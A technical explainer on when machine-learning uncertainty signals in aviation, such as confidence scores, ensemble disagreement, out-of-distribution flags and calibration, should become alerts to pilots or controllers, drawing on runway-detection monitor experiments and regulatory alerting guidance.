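# Turning machine-learning uncertainty estimates into operator alerts in aviation

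## The argument for alerting operators to a model's uncertainty

Machine-learned models are programs that learn their behaviour from example data instead of following rules written by an engineer. In aviation, developers use them for perception, such as finding a runway in a camera image, and for prediction, such as estimating where an aircraft will be in a few minutes. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) includes a use case of each kind in its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024) and has since proposed detailed specifications on the trustworthiness of AI in aviation.

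Many of these models produce an uncertainty signal along with their answer, which is a number or flag that helps indicate how far to rely on that answer. The signal may be a confidence score, a measure of disagreement among several models given the same input, or a flag for input that differs from the training data. A monitor is a component that accepts or rejects a model's output while the model runs, often based on an uncertainty signal. The open question is when the signal should become an alert to the operator, meaning the pilot, remote pilot or air traffic controller who receives it.

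Neural networks tend to fail without any visible sign of error. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) lists excessive confidence in wrong answers as a known weakness of neural networks. When a network mistakes a taxiway for the runway, the box it draws on the display looks just as crisp as a correct one. If the software contains evidence that the box is mistaken, it seems wrong to withhold that evidence from the pilot.

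### From a score to an alert

An aircraft on final approach is 3 nautical miles from the runway and flying at 120 knots, so it will arrive in 90 seconds. In each image from a forward-facing camera, a learned detector draws a rectangle around the runway, and other software calculates the aircraft's position from the runway's location in the image. A monitor checks the detector ten times a second, or 900 frames over the approach.

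Suppose that glare washes out part of the image. The monitor computes a score for the frame and flags the frame if the score is on the wrong side of a threshold. A single frame lasts a tenth of a second, far too short to justify an alert, so a filter requires a pattern over time, such as 8 flags in the last 10 frames. Once the pattern appears, the alerting system assigns the condition a priority relative to other demands on the crew's attention, then presents a light, a line of text, a tone or a spoken phrase. With this filter, the earliest possible alert comes 0.7 seconds after the first flagged frame, and the aircraft flies another 43 metres in that time.

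*Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on designing alerts for large airliners, treats this whole chain as one function: sensing a condition, processing it, assigning its urgency and presenting the alert. That seems right, because a poorly designed filter can turn a good uncertainty score into a bad alert. Research on uncertainty signals mostly covers only the score.

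### A dangerous world or an unreliable model

A hazard alert means that something in the world is probably dangerous, such as traffic on a collision course. A function alert means that the operator should not rely on a system at the moment. Both meanings are old, and the US Department of Transportation's *Considerations for Alerting* (2013) includes both in the definitions it collects from FAA documents. In those definitions, an alert from the collision avoidance system TCAS concerns a converging aircraft or a potential collision, while an alert from a satellite navigation receiver means that the receiver's positioning performance falls short of the integrity requirements.

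Like the satellite receiver's alert, the runway detector's alert tells the crew that they have lost one source of information about the aircraft's path, even if nothing is wrong with the aircraft or the path itself. Regulators already treat such notices as full alerts. The Certification Management Team is a joint body of the US, European, Canadian and Brazilian authorities. Its *Interpretation differences in addressing Flight Crew Alerting 25.1322* (2021) states that any visual indication of an abnormal system condition on a pilot's primary flight display is part of the alerting function and must meet the rules for alerts.

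Air traffic controllers already have a hazard alert called the short-term conflict alert, which uses surveillance tracks to warn of aircraft that may come too close to each other. According to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European partnership for air traffic management research, it gives up to two minutes' warning, and controllers should assess the situation and act immediately. A similar alert could use a learned trajectory predictor. *FlowATC* (2026) describes a predictor that generates 20 possible future trajectories for an aircraft and turns their end points into a density map, which conflict-risk software could take as input. *Fast Surrogate Models for Adaptive Aircraft Trajectory Prediction in En route Airspace* (2026) comes from a research partnership that includes NATS, the British air traffic service provider, so interest in such predictors extends beyond academia.

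An alerting system built on such a predictor might pair each of one aircraft's 20 futures with each of the other's, which gives 400 combinations. If the two aircraft move independently, the share of combinations in which they come closer than the required separation estimates the probability of a conflict. The system would alert the controller when that share passes a threshold.

In *FlowATC*, the density is narrow for an aircraft flying straight and spreads sideways for one about to turn, because the time of the turn is uncertain. The predictor is working properly when it produces that wide spread, so the spread belongs in the conflict probability and is no reason to tell the controller that the predictor has failed. The controller should get a function alert when the traffic or weather is so unlike the training data that the spread itself can't be trusted. The controller then also knows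 that the absence of a conflict alert carries no information, because the predictor is out of action.

### Missed, false and nuisance alerts

A missed alert occurs when the condition is present but the operator gets no alert, or gets one too late to use. A false alert signals a condition that is not present. A nuisance alert occurs when the system works as designed but the operator does not need the alert in that situation.

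On the example approach, the detector might box a taxiway for five seconds while the monitor accepts every frame, which would be a missed alert. Low sun might push the score across the threshold while the box is correctly on the runway, causing a false alert. Or the detector might fail when the crew already has the runway in sight and is flying by hand, in which case the alert would be correct but a nuisance.

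FAA guidance draws a different line between false and nuisance alerts, calling an alert false only if a failure of the alerting system or its sensor caused it. A learned monitor that rejects a good frame has applied its threshold as designed, so under the FAA's wording the result would be a nuisance alert. The distinction makes little legal difference, because the rule itself, the FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), requires designers to minimise the effects of both. It matters a lot for engineering, because a mechanic can replace a broken sensor, but a score that separates good frames from bad ones poorly will keep producing wrong alerts even when the equipment is working.

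It is also hard to define the condition that a function alert reports. If a monitor correctly flags an image as unlike the training data but the detector still finds the runway, the alert is true judged by the input and false judged by the output. Dario and colleagues judge by the output and count every rejected frame with a correct detection against the monitor. This convention is more useful for an operator, because a pilot wants to know whether to trust the detection.

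The same FAA rule sorts flight crew alerts by urgency. A warning is for conditions that require the crew's immediate awareness and immediate response. A caution is for conditions that require immediate awareness and a later response. An advisory is for conditions that require awareness and may require a later response.

### Six premises

The case for alerting an operator to a model's uncertainty rests on six premises:

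1. The signal separates the model's errors from its correct outputs.
2. Its numbers keep their meaning in the conditions that the model meets.
3. Enough of the alerts are true for the operator to act on them.
4. Thresholds and filters keep the alert rate tolerable and the alert timely.
5. The alert has a rank and a form that the operator understands.
6. The operator then has a better option, and the time to take it.

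If any of these premises fails, so does the case for alerting the operator. The signal may still be worth having, because software can use it to discard a frame, fall back on another sensor or switch a function off without involving anybody.

Dario and colleagues ran a first test of the premise about separation, using almost the same approach as in the example. They took YOLOv5-n, a small general-purpose object detector, and tuned it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways, seen from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles away. They then tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. They counted a detection as correct only if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes was at least 70% of the area the two boxes cover together. By that standard, the detector got 20.2% of the images wrong.

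The detector has three monitors. The first checks the aircraft's position and attitude against the operational design domain, the conditions the model was designed for. The second compares the image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy and quantity of edges with their ranges in the training data. The third compares the detector's internal values with those that accompanied correct detections in training. The table converts the monitors' results into the terms that matter for an alert.

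| Monitor | Share of wrong frames rejected | Share of correct frames rejected | Share of rejected frames that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 23% | 20% | 22% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Detector's internal values | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| All three together | 48% | 39% | 24% |

The baseline for the last column is 20%, the share of wrong frames in the whole test set. Frames rejected by the image monitor or the check on operating conditions were barely more likely to be wrong than frames picked at random. Only rejections based on the internal values were a useful sign of error, and even that monitor missed four out of five errors. The other two are meant to catch unsuitable inputs, which a detector often handles correctly. The detector is also simple, and the monitors are deliberately simple. Still, Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too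 many good frames for use in safety-critical systems.

A signal that works well enough in the laboratory can also become unreliable when conditions change. When the same researchers added heavy random noise to the images, the detector's error rate rose to 82%. The monitor on internal values hardly responded. The detector's error rate on the frames this monitor accepted rose from 18% on clean images to 89% under heavy noise, and nothing in the monitor's output would have shown the change. The image monitor detected the noise and rejected every frame, including the 18% that the detector still got right.

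Numerical uncertainty estimates have the same weakness. In *Probabilistic Prediction of Estimated Time of Arrival*, Förster and Fricke (2024) trained a model on arrivals at Phoenix in the first half of August 2022. It outputs a probability distribution over the time left until landing, which can be tested by checking, for example, whether its 90% intervals contain the true time in 90% of cases. In late August, the intervals contained the true time slightly less often than they should have. In the first week of December, the model greatly understated its uncertainty. The model doesn't issue conflict alerts, but a conflict alert that used such distributions would have the same problem when a probability threshold chosen in summer was applied to winter traffic.

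In a smaller finding relevant to separation, their study also showed that the spread of the model's predictions rose and fell chiefly with the aircraft's altitude (a rank correlation of 0.86) and speed (0.78), both of which are high when the aircraft is still far from landing. The spread had almost no relation to the wind. A fixed threshold on the spread would therefore mostly pick out aircraft that are far from landing, and the controller can already see which aircraft those are.

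The share of alerts that are true depends on how often the model fails as well as on the monitor. The runway detector's error rate of one in five raises the figures in the last column of the table, since even a random flag would be right a fifth of the time. A detector fit for service would have to fail far less often, and unless false flags became rarer at the same pace, the share of true alerts would fall. According to the FAA's guidance, frequent false and nuisance alerts increase the crew's workload and reduce their confidence in the alerting system, and the crew may ignore a real alert.

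The number of alerts is a separate problem from whether they are correct. If the rejection rates on the clean test images carried over to the 900 frames of the example approach, the monitor on internal values would reject about 95 frames and the three monitors together about 370. Successive video frames resemble one another much more than test images do, so the rejections would probably come in runs, and the number of alerts would depend heavily on the filter. A stricter filter removes more alerts but delays the rest. Designers of the controllers' conflict alert face the same trade-off. SESAR describes the system as hard to develop because it must keep false alerts to a minimum and still give timely warning of every real conflict.

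The authorities have struggled with the premise about rank and form even for conventional equipment. EASA held that a red failure flag on the primary flight display breaks the rule if the condition does not need the crew's immediate awareness and action; the American, Canadian and Brazilian authorities disagreed. The Certification Management Team took fifteen meetings to agree that failure flags on this display count as alerts. It left open how urgent an alert should be when a crew loses guidance during an approach, which is close to what happens when the runway detector drops out. EASA has demanded a warning for such a loss of guidance on some projects.

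The case for an alert also depends on what the operator can do in response. A pilot who learns that the runway detector is unreliable can turn to another navigation source, look out of the window or break off the approach. If the aircraft already combines several such sources automatically, the alert may add nothing. Under the FAA's guidance for ordinary sensors, losing one of several may not call for an alert, but losing the only one should. EASA warns in *EASA Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2026) that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and during an approach the pilot may have too little time to respond. An alert at 2 nautical miles leaves a minute to cross-check and decide. At 0.08 nautical miles, the near end of the range for which Dario and colleagues trained their detector, it leaves less than two and a half seconds.

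## What confidence scores, ensemble disagreement and out-of-distribution flags measure

Whether an uncertainty signal separates a model's errors from its correct outputs depends on what goes into the signal. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) surveys proposed monitors and sorts them by where they attach to the model. Some models estimate their own uncertainty as part of their output. Separate monitors examine the model's input, its internal values, its output or the readings of another sensor. None of these gives access to the right answer, so every uncertainty signal measures error only indirectly.

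### Confidence scores

A classifier finishes its calculation with one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, z₂ and so on into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A classifier's confidence score is usually the largest of the probabilities that the softmax function computes from its logits. For example, if a classifier labels a strip of tarmac and its logits for runway, taxiway and road are 4, 1 and 0, its confidence score for runway is 94%.

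Softmax depends only on the differences between the logits, so logits of 4, 1 and 0 and logits of −6, −9 and −10 both give the top class 94%. The second set is far lower, which may mean that the image resembles none of the classes. Some monitors therefore use the logits before softmax normalises them. The energy score, for example, uses log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is 4.07 for the first set and −5.93 for the second.

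*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that confidence scores measure uncertainty about which known label to assign, not about whether any of the labels fits. A network trained only to tell cars from trucks may confidently label a dog as a truck if the dog shares some of the features that distinguish trucks from cars. According to Ferreira and colleagues, monitors based on softmax scores show promise at detecting unfamiliar input but seem to do worse at detecting errors. Whether outputs with a score of 94% are right 94% of the time is a separate question, called calibration.

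An object detector, such as the runway detector, gives each box a confidence score and discards boxes that score below a threshold, which Dario and colleagues set at 0.695. If the detector misses the runway altogether, there is no box to score, so a monitor that reads only the scores of the remaining boxes can't detect the failure.

### Predictive variance

A model that outputs a position can also output an estimate of its own error. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, trained a network to find reference points such as the runway's corners in an image. For each coordinate, the network outputs a position μ and a standard deviation σ. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood, which for a coordinate with true value y is, apart from a constant:

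(y − μ)² / 2σ² + log σ

If the position is off by 4 pixels, this penalty is 8 for σ = 1, 1.9 for σ = 4 and 2.8 for σ = 16. It is smallest when σ equals the error, so the network learns to output a wide spread for the kinds of image on which it makes large errors in training. Developers can also add such a spread to a detector that is already trained. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) describes a way to do this and shows the results for runway corners as ellipses of 95% probability.

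The spread's weakness is that it comes from the same network and training images as the position. Valentin and colleagues warn that on unfamiliar input the network may be highly confident and severely wrong. They therefore add a check against the known shape of the runway, adapted from the method that satellite navigation receivers use to detect a faulty satellite signal. The software finds the aircraft position and attitude that best fit the detected points, calculates where the points should appear from there, and rejects the frame if the mismatch is too large for the predicted spreads. Four corners give eight image coordinates, and fitting the position and attitude uses six, which leaves two for the check. The check can catch one misplaced corner, but not four misplaced corners that together look like the same runway seen from somewhere else.

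### Ensemble disagreement

A deep ensemble consists of several copies of a network, each trained from different random starting weights and with the training examples in a different order. In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) call deep ensembles the gold standard among the methods they survey and say that adding members beyond five brings diminishing returns.

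For classification, the standard measure of uncertainty is entropy, −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ. With two classes it runs from 0 bits for a certain answer to 1 bit for an even split. The entropy of the ensemble's averaged prediction has two parts:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the members + mutual information

The average entropy of the ensemble members' predictions is high when each member's own prediction is uncertain, and researchers usually read it as ambiguity in the input. The mutual information is high when the members' predictions differ from each other, and researchers read it as a gap in what the model has learned.

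Suppose that the camera is pointing at a taxiway, and five members each give a probability that it is a runway.

| Probability of "runway" from each member | Average | Entropy of the average (bits) | Average entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 0.69 |

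In the top row, all five members are wrong, yet the total uncertainty is the lowest in the table and the mutual information is zero, so no threshold on disagreement would produce an alert. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) measures this failure with "average wrong agreement", the share of pairwise comparisons in which two members agree and are both wrong. Five members make ten pairs, and in the top row all ten agree on a wrong answer, so the value is 1. A developer can calculate it on labelled test images, but it can't be calculated in flight, where the right answer isn't known.

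Networks trained on the same data can share so many errors that they disagree less often than they are wrong. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) reports on 100 networks that sorted images into 100 classes. Networks that differed only in their starting weights got 68% of the test images wrong, but two of them disagreed on only 59%. When the networks also had different training data, the error rate was the same and the disagreement rose to 69%. The members of an ordinary deep ensemble share their training data, so their disagreement is likely to understate their error rate.

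Ensemble members trained on the same data can also learn the same shortcut, meaning a pattern that predicts the answer in training but not elsewhere. Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, trained ensembles of three to sort the handwritten digits 1 to 9 into three groups, then tested them on zeros. When the colour of the training images revealed the group, the members gave confident, conflicting answers for most of the zeros. Without the colour cue, they disagreed fully on only a few zeros, although the zeros were just as unfamiliar. When the cue was a single coloured pixel in every training image, the members began to agree again later in training. Disagreement therefore depended on what the members had learned as well as on how unfamiliar the input was. Five runway detectors trained on the same images could all learn to identify a runway as a long pale strip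 leading away from the camera, which also describes a taxiway.

*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that replace engineering simulations, explains that ensemble disagreement is measured without comparing an input to the training inputs. Disagreement can therefore reveal an unfamiliar input only if the ensemble members give different outputs for it, and developers have to test whether they do.

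For a predicted quantity such as a position, the total variance is the average of the members' own variances plus the variance of their means, which measures their disagreement. For example, five trajectory predictors might estimate how far an aircraft will be from its present track in a few minutes. If all five predict 0 nautical miles with a standard deviation of 2, the total variance is 4, all of it from the members' own variances. If they predict −3, −1, 0, 1 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, the total is 4.25, of which 4 comes from disagreement. A threshold on total variance would barely distinguish these cases, although only the second is a reason to consider a function alert.

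The arithmetic does not cleanly separate chance from ignorance. Gillis and Trappenberg call the split a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either, depending on the model and its inputs. For example, much of the apparent chance in the turn would disappear if the predictor also received the heading the pilot had selected. The mutual information can also stay low when the members' predictions differ, if those predictions are vague.

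### Distance from the training data

Distance-based scores do compare the input with the training data. They usually work on features, the numbers that a network computes in one of its last layers. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance. For an input with features e, and a class whose training examples have mean μ and covariance matrix S, the squared distance is:

(e − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (e − μ)

The covariance matrix scales each feature's deviation by how much that feature normally varies. If features are uncorrelated, a deviation of 5 adds 25 to the squared distance when the feature's standard deviation is 1 and 0.25 when it is 10. The monitor flags an input if its distance to the nearest class exceeds a threshold. Other monitors measure the distance to the nearest individual training examples.

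All these scores assume that unfamiliar inputs have features far from those of the training data. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) finds that they work well on inputs very different from the training data and much less well on inputs close to it. The close inputs are the greater worry on an approach, where a taxiway is more likely to cause confusion than an image with nothing like a runway in it.

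Li and colleagues trace part of the problem to the features. They trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. When a dog image was paired at random with a familiar one, the Mahalanobis distance rated the dog as less familiar only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The network had not been trained to tell cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped, and a better distance formula can't recover information that the features lack. In larger networks, even a classifier trained on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images could not fully separate the harder sets. No real monitor has the advantage of that training.

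The monitor on internal values that Dario and colleagues tested is related to these scores but simpler. It records the logits for correct detections in training, groups them, and draws a box around each group from the lowest to the highest value. In operation, it rejects a detection whose logits fall outside every box. The boxes exclude wrong detections, as Guérin, Delmas and colleagues suggested in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022). They found that this exclusion raised the share of errors that a similar monitor caught from 75% to 77%.

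### Rules about operating conditions

A monitor can also check whether the flight is within the operational design domain, without using the model. Dario and colleagues check six values. The aircraft must be 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway, within 4 degrees of its centreline, and on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, with roll, pitch and yaw also within limits. Engineers can verify such rules line by line, which they can't do with a neural network.

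The rules are only as reliable as their definition of the domain and the data they use. The domain also requires clear daylight and excludes fog and rain, but the synthetic images include no weather data, so the monitor doesn't check the weather. The monitor also needs the aircraft's position from a source other than the camera, such as satellite navigation. If that source fails, the crew loses the check when they most need the camera.

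The image monitor flags an image if any of the four properties it measures, such as brightness, falls in an extreme tail of that property's training distribution, for example the lowest or highest 1%. Such limits flag some ordinary images by design. With these 1% limits, the monitor would flag up to 8% of the training images.

### Unfamiliar input and wrong output

A model can give correct answers on unfamiliar input, and it can also make mistakes on familiar input. Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of test photographs and found that their classifier still got many of them right. It correctly classified 94% of the originals, 80% at a brightness factor of 2, 55% at 3 and 38% at 4. The series has no natural point at which the images become out-of-distribution. A monitor that rejected every image at a factor of 2 would discard four correct answers for each wrong one.

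The researchers also measured how many of a network's errors a flawless OOD detector would catch. They simulated the detector using the known labels and tested it in 54 scenarios, pairing each of 27 datasets with two network designs. In some scenarios, the unfamiliar images showed objects from classes the network had never learned, so its answers to them were all wrong and the detector caught all of those errors. The median share of total errors caught in these scenarios was still below 93%, because the network also made mistakes on familiar images, which the detector did not flag. The shares were even lower when the unfamiliar images were corrupted or deliberately manipulated versions of familiar ones.

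Those figures come from test sets with many unfamiliar images, and the mix would be different in service. If 1 input in 100 were unfamiliar and always produced an error, and the network got 6% of familiar inputs wrong, a flawless OOD detector would catch only about 14% of all errors.

Guérin and colleagues conclude that developers should judge monitors by the model errors they catch. They call an input "out of model scope" if the model gets it wrong. (*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses the same term for an input that fails to produce the internal features a landing network's output relies on.) When Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors in the 54 scenarios, which monitor looked best depended on whether they judged the monitors by errors caught or by unfamiliar inputs detected. Ferreira and colleagues could not say which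 methods work best, because studies evaluate them differently and reach conflicting results.

Unfamiliar input may still be worth flagging, because the developer's test results are weak evidence of how the model performs on input unlike anything in the tests. A correct output on such input is partly luck. Flagging is most useful for a model that almost never fails within its design domain, since leaving the domain is then the main danger. If a detector gets one familiar image in five wrong, an out-of-distribution flag will miss most of its errors.

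### Three monitors on runway images

The experiment by Dario and colleagues, in which the runway detector got a fifth of the clean test images wrong, puts three kinds of signal on one scale. The images come from LARD, a public dataset for runway detection. The checks on operating conditions and image properties come before the detector, and the check on its internal values comes after. Three measures, each a share of all images, describe the result:

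- Safety gain is the share of images that the detector gets wrong and the monitor rejects.
- Residual hazard is the share that the detector gets wrong and the monitor accepts.
- Availability cost is the share that the detector gets right and the monitor rejects.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the detector's error rate, apart from rounding.

| Monitors in use | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
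|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| Operating conditions | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 |
| Image properties | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 |
| Internal values | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 |
| Operating conditions and internal values | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 |

Adding the image monitor to the other two has the least favorable trade-off of the additions. It raises the safety gain by 0.023 and the availability cost by 0.108, so nearly five good images are rejected for each additional error caught.

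The three monitors together caught 48% of the errors, close to the 51% expected if they rejected wrong images independently of one another. They therefore overlap about as much as unrelated monitors would. Dario and colleagues take the rising safety gain as evidence that the monitors complement each other, but the gain doesn't show that each one catches a different kind of error.

In a second experiment, the researchers added brightness, two kinds of blur, fog and random noise to the same images, each at three strengths. The position data stayed the same, so only the image monitor and the monitor on internal values could react.

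| Corruption | Detector's error rate | Image properties: safety gain | Image properties: availability cost | Internal values: safety gain | Internal values: availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 0.242 | 0.089 | 0.311 | 0.050 | 0.076 |
| Heavy fog | 0.293 | 0.281 | 0.666 | 0.080 | 0.090 |
| Medium frosted blur | 0.386 | 0.060 | 0.134 | 0.062 | 0.108 |
| Light noise | 0.319 | 0.319 | 0.679 | 0.039 | 0.114 |
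| Heavy noise | 0.816 | 0.816 | 0.184 | 0.047 | 0.085 |

In heavy fog, the image monitor rejected 95% of the images. The detector was wrong on 30% of the rejected images, compared with 29% of all the foggy images, so a rejection indicated fog but gave almost no information about whether the detector had failed. The rejections were correct under the rules because the design domain excludes fog, even though most of the detections were good.

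Medium frosted blur nearly doubled the detector's error rate compared with clean images, but the same monitor rejected 19% of images in both conditions. Its four properties evidently do not capture this kind of damage.

On noisy images, the monitor on internal values rejected a larger share of the images that the detector got right than of those it got wrong. The shares were 46% and 6% in heavy noise, and 17% and 12% in light noise. This is probably because the monitor checks the values behind each detected box, and a detector that finds no runway in the noise produces no box to check. For an operator who received alerts from this monitor in such noise, the detector would be more likely to be right when the alert was on than when it was off.

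Dario and colleagues consider the high rejection rates on corrupted images acceptable because such corruption is rare. High rejection rates are easier to accept for sensor noise than for fog, since crews would most want help finding the runway when visibility is poor. The researchers still judge that the monitors reject too many good images overall, and they call this a major open challenge for all three kinds of monitor.

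The experiment used only synthetic images, including synthetic fog and noise, and left out the real landing footage in the dataset. Each clean image contained exactly one runway, so the experiment didn't test what happens when there is none. It required 70% overlap between the predicted and true boxes instead of the usual 50%, so some of the errors were slightly misplaced boxes, which would matter less to a pilot than a box on a taxiway. The monitors were basic, and more advanced ones might reject fewer good images. The experiment also treated every image separately, whereas an alerting system could use the pattern of rejections over time.

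## Calibration, and why it fails under distribution shift

Suppose an alert appears whenever the runway detector's confidence falls below 90%. Whoever chose that threshold assumed that about 90% of detections scored at 90% are correct. If only 70% are, the scores may still rank correct detections above incorrect ones, but nobody can use the scores to work out how many errors the threshold lets through.

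### Comparing confidence with accuracy

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write this as a condition for every confidence p between 0 and 1:

P(prediction is correct | confidence = p) = p

Few predictions share exactly the same confidence, so researchers group a model's predictions on a labelled test set into bins by confidence and compute each bin's average confidence and accuracy. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points lie below it.

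The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m and n is the total. The table shows invented results for 10,000 runway detections.

| Confidence | Detections | Average confidence | Share correct | Errors implied by confidence | Actual errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 400 | 60% | 70% | 160 | 120 |
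| 70–90% | 600 | 80% | 87% | 120 | 78 |
| 90–99% | 1,000 | 95% | 98% | 50 | 20 |
| 99–100% | 8,000 | 99.8% | 98.4% | 16 | 128 |
| All | 10,000 | 96.5% | 96.5% | 346 | 346 |

The detector's average confidence exactly matches how often it is right. Its ECE is 0.04 × 10 + 0.06 × 7 + 0.10 × 3 + 0.80 × 1.4, or 2.2 percentage points, close to what Guo and colleagues achieved on a large photograph collection after recalibrating their networks.

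If the system alerts the crew whenever confidence is below 99%, 8,000 detections raise no alert. The scores imply that 16 of these are wrong, but 128 are, eight times as many. Of the 2,000 detections that do raise an alert, the scores imply that 330 are wrong, but only 218 are, so the alerts are justified less often than the scores imply. These errors have little effect on the ECE, because it measures gaps in percentage points and a gap of 1.4 points is small. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also define a maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin. In the table, that is the 10-point gap in the bottom bin, where the detector is underconfident.

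Wide bins make the problem even harder to see. With a single bin from 90% to 100%, the table would show 66 implied errors and 148 actual ones, just over twice as many. Guo and colleagues use 15 equal bins, so their top bin runs from 93% to 100%. Narrower bins need more data. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.2%, a developer needs about 1,500 independent detections with no errors. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) adds that estimates of the ECE can be strongly biased.

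A well-calibrated model doesn't necessarily give a useful signal. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado et al., 2019) points out that a model is perfectly calibrated but uninformative if it gives every input the same probability, equal to the overall frequency of the outcome. For example, a detector that is right on 80% of frames would be calibrated if it scored every frame at 80%, but no threshold could pick out the bad frames. The Brier score penalises this. In its simplest form, it is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The constant score of 80% gets 0.16, while confidences of 100% on every right frame and 0% on every wrong one get 0.

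### Boxes and positions

An object detector's calibration depends on what counts as a correct box. The same scores can be calibrated if a box must overlap the true one by 50% to count as correct, but overconfident if it must overlap by 70%. The calculation also leaves out runways the detector misses, because they have no score.

Calibration can also vary with an object's size in the image. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* reports noticeably worse calibration for small objects than for large ones, and weights small objects more heavily in training to reduce the difference. A runway looks about 37 times wider from 0.08 nautical miles than from 3, so calibration averaged over the whole approach could hide overconfidence at long range, where the crew would have the most time to act on an alert.

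A model that predicts a position or a time with a spread is calibrated if its intervals contain the true value as often as stated. The average coverage error is the mean absolute difference between the stated and actual percentages over many confidence levels. A model that gives every image the same spread can pass this test. Researchers therefore also group predictions by stated spread and check whether the errors in each group are as large as the spread implies. The expected normalised calibration error summarises those comparisons.

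The two measures can move in opposite directions. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* includes tests in which a network locates joints such as knees and elbows in photographs of people. For the larger version of one network, rescaling the spreads cut the normalised calibration error from 0.154 to 0.081 but raised the average coverage error from 0.025 to 0.060. Extreme errors were more common than in a normal distribution, so spreads wide enough to account for them were probably too wide for ordinary errors. Using a distribution with heavier tails reduced the coverage error to 0.002. A developer who wants alerts for rare, large errors therefore has to check the shape of the distribution as well as its width.

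### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues showed that newer networks were more accurate but less well calibrated than older ones. On a set of photographs in 100 classes, a small network of an older design had an ECE of 4.9%, and a much deeper network had one of 16.5%. They linked the change to larger networks and weaker regularisation (constraints against fitting the training data too closely). Once a network classifies almost every training image correctly, it can still reduce its training penalty by becoming more confident, so its confidence outgrows its accuracy on new images.

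Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by one number T before the softmax:

confidence = maxₖ softmax(z / T)ₖ

For the logits 4, 1 and 0, the confidence is 94% with T = 1 and 74% with T = 2. The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on labelled images held back from training. The method has only one adjustable number, but it cut the deep network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

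Temperature scaling doesn't change the predicted class. If a detector has a single logit per box, scaling also keeps the boxes in the same order, so the recalibrated detector catches the same errors for the same number of alerts. In the joint-location tests, the measure of how well the spreads ranked good points above bad ones was 0.948 for the larger network both before and after calibration. Calibration helps a designer interpret a threshold, but it doesn't fix a score that separates errors poorly.

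The method assumes that the held-back images and the images in service come from the same distribution. Suppose a detector that chooses between runway and taxiway produces a runway logit 3 higher than the taxiway logit. Softmax turns this lead into a confidence of 95%. If detections with this lead are right 80% of the time in clear weather, T = 2.2 corrects the score. If they are right only 60% of the time in haze, the correct value would be 7.4, but the software still uses 2.2 and reports 80%. The correction would still work if haze reduced the lead by enough to match the drop in accuracy, but the fitting procedure does not ensure this.

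### What happens when the images change

Ovadia and colleagues tested how well such corrections work when the data change. They applied 16 kinds of distortion, each at five strengths, to two collections of photographs. Temperature scaling kept the ECE low under mild distortion, but it rose significantly as the distortion grew. The correction was still better than none on these images, but on advertising data in which the researchers had randomly replaced some of the categories, it gave worse Brier scores than the uncorrected model. Ensembles of ten networks did best under strong distortion of the photographs, although their uncertainty estimates also got worse.

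Those networks are old by the standards of the field, and some newer ones behave differently. According to *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), current image classifiers tend to be underconfident on familiar images. Distortion pushes them towards overconfidence, leaving them close to calibrated or slightly overconfident, so their ECE can be lower on distorted images than on familiar ones. This improvement applies to raw scores and depends on two errors offsetting each other. If a developer corrects the underconfidence on clear-weather images, haze may then make the classifier overconfident.

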